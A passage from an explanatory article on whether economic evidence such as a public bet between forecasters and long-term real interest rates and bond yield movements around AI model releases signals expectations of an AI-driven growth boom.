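- A neutral arbiter decides any dispute.

At these odds, someone who cares only about the expected payoff should bet on fast growth if its probability is above 20 percent and against it if the probability is lower. The bettors' own estimates may differ from 20 percent. Moll considers even ten percent growth extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, so he might have accepted much worse odds.

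The break-even point also depends on what money would be worth in a boom. If an extra dollar were worth half as much to people who had become much richer, the $4 won on a $1 stake would be worth only as much to them as $2 is now. Both sides would then break even if the probability of a boom were 33 percent. MacAskill's case is different because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks and might need the money more in a boom.

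MacAskill would narrowly win the bet under Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which GDP grows by 16.6 percent in the final year, or about 16 percent per person.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the disagreement as genuine and favors Moll's side. But the bet is weak evidence about growth, because five people chose to take part and nobody else can trade on the outcome, so the odds won't change as new information arrives.

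### Why a boom should raise interest rates

Bond markets involve far more people and money than forecasting or betting on AI does. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to work out whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and some will want to borrow against their future income. Less saving and more borrowing raise interest rates. People who expected AI to cause human extinction would also have little reason to save. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe, while low rates would suggest that they expect neither.

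Economists usually write the link between growth and interest rates as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + θ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per head. The constant ρ measures how impatient people are, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If θ is 1, raising expected growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the real interest rate by eight percentage points.

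The effect is much smaller if investors are unsure, because a bond's payout is worth most in the futures where people have stayed relatively poor. Suppose investors think growth per head might stay at 2 percent for ten years and then jump to 10 percent for the next 20. Otherwise it stays at 2 percent throughout. With θ at 1, the 30-year real rate rises by these amounts:

| Probability investors give the boom | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
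|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 1.7 points |
| 80% | 3.4 points |
| 100% | 5.3 points |

Doubling θ would double the last figure but raise the first to only 0.7 points. Interest rates can therefore show whether investors are nearly certain of a boom, but it's hard to tell from them whether investors see a 5 percent chance or a 20 percent chance.

Chow and colleagues found some evidence that real interest rates and growth are linked. For inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They found a similar link between real rates and expected growth using surveys of forecasters in 89 countries. But the American bond data run only from 1999 to 2022, which leaves just four year-end yields to compare with growth over the following 20 years. None of the four countries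 came close to ten percent growth, so applying the link to an AI boom means extrapolating far beyond the data.

### What interest rates have done

In a blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Real rates have risen since then. In June 2025, US inflation-protected bonds yielded 1.99 percent over ten years and 2.57 percent over 30 (Enna, *Let's take the long view on real yields*, 2025). The ten-year yield had reached 2.91 percent by December 2, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). At an auction in August 2026, the 30-year bond sold at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest in nearly 25 years.

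These rates are far lower than they would be if investors were nearly certain of a boom. The 30-year yield rose by 0.4 points between June 2025 and August 2026, less than the rise the table gives for a 20 percent chance of a boom. Yields were also higher in October 2001, when a 30-year bond sold at 3.465 percent. Klein (2026) argues in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, from the experience of the 1990s, that real rates should be higher than they are if technology is about to raise productivity growth for a sustained period.

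AI may not explain much of the recent rise either. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that the increase in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 was mostly in real rates rather than in compensation for higher expected inflation. But *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Tipswatch, 2026) attributes most of the year's rise in real yields to an inflation shock, which can raise them if investors expect the central bank to respond. A boom that began in the late 2030s should also have little effect on a ten-year yield.

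Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, looked directly for AI's effect on the natural real rate, which is roughly the short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. This rate has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. Over the three days around each major AI release, however, each of their four estimates of the rate fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall increase, and they call the rest a puzzle.

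*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a similar pattern around the dates of 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

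In the simplest theory, good news about AI should have raised yields. Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's basic model implies that the 30 releases together lowered expected consumption growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, most of America's usual 2 percent. They find this drop surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

### Why a boom might not show up in interest rates

A boom could lower interest rates if most of the gains went to a small group. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces a summary of economist Caleb Maresca's model, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero. In the model, as Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer, so they save more.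 This objection applies directly to ten percent growth, and it could matter in a boom like Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which owners of capital receive virtually all the gains.

Theory doesn't settle which way interest rates should move, however. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds that expecting transformative AI could raise rates significantly, well before any breakthrough. Central bankers disagree as well. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, thinks AI will hold down inflation, leaving room for lower rates.

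Two other explanations for the falls in yields around AI releases are compatible with faster growth. If AI enriches wealthy households, which save a larger share of their income, they will have more money to put into bonds, which would lower yields. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi's data are some evidence against the second explanation, because the cost of insuring against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

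The type of growth matters too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A person with ten times as many of the same goods would get little from an extra dollar. But if growth brought medicines and other products that nobody can buy today, an extra dollar might still be worth a lot, and people would have good reason to keep saving.

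Even if the theory is right, investors may be wrong. Someone who thinks 30-year rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds, but might lose money for years before AI raised rates. Investors have stronger incentives to be accurate than people answering a survey, and bond prices combine the views of far more people. But investors know that US growth has stayed near 2 percent for 150 years, and no one can tell from a bond yield whether they have studied AI closely or assumed that this record will continue.
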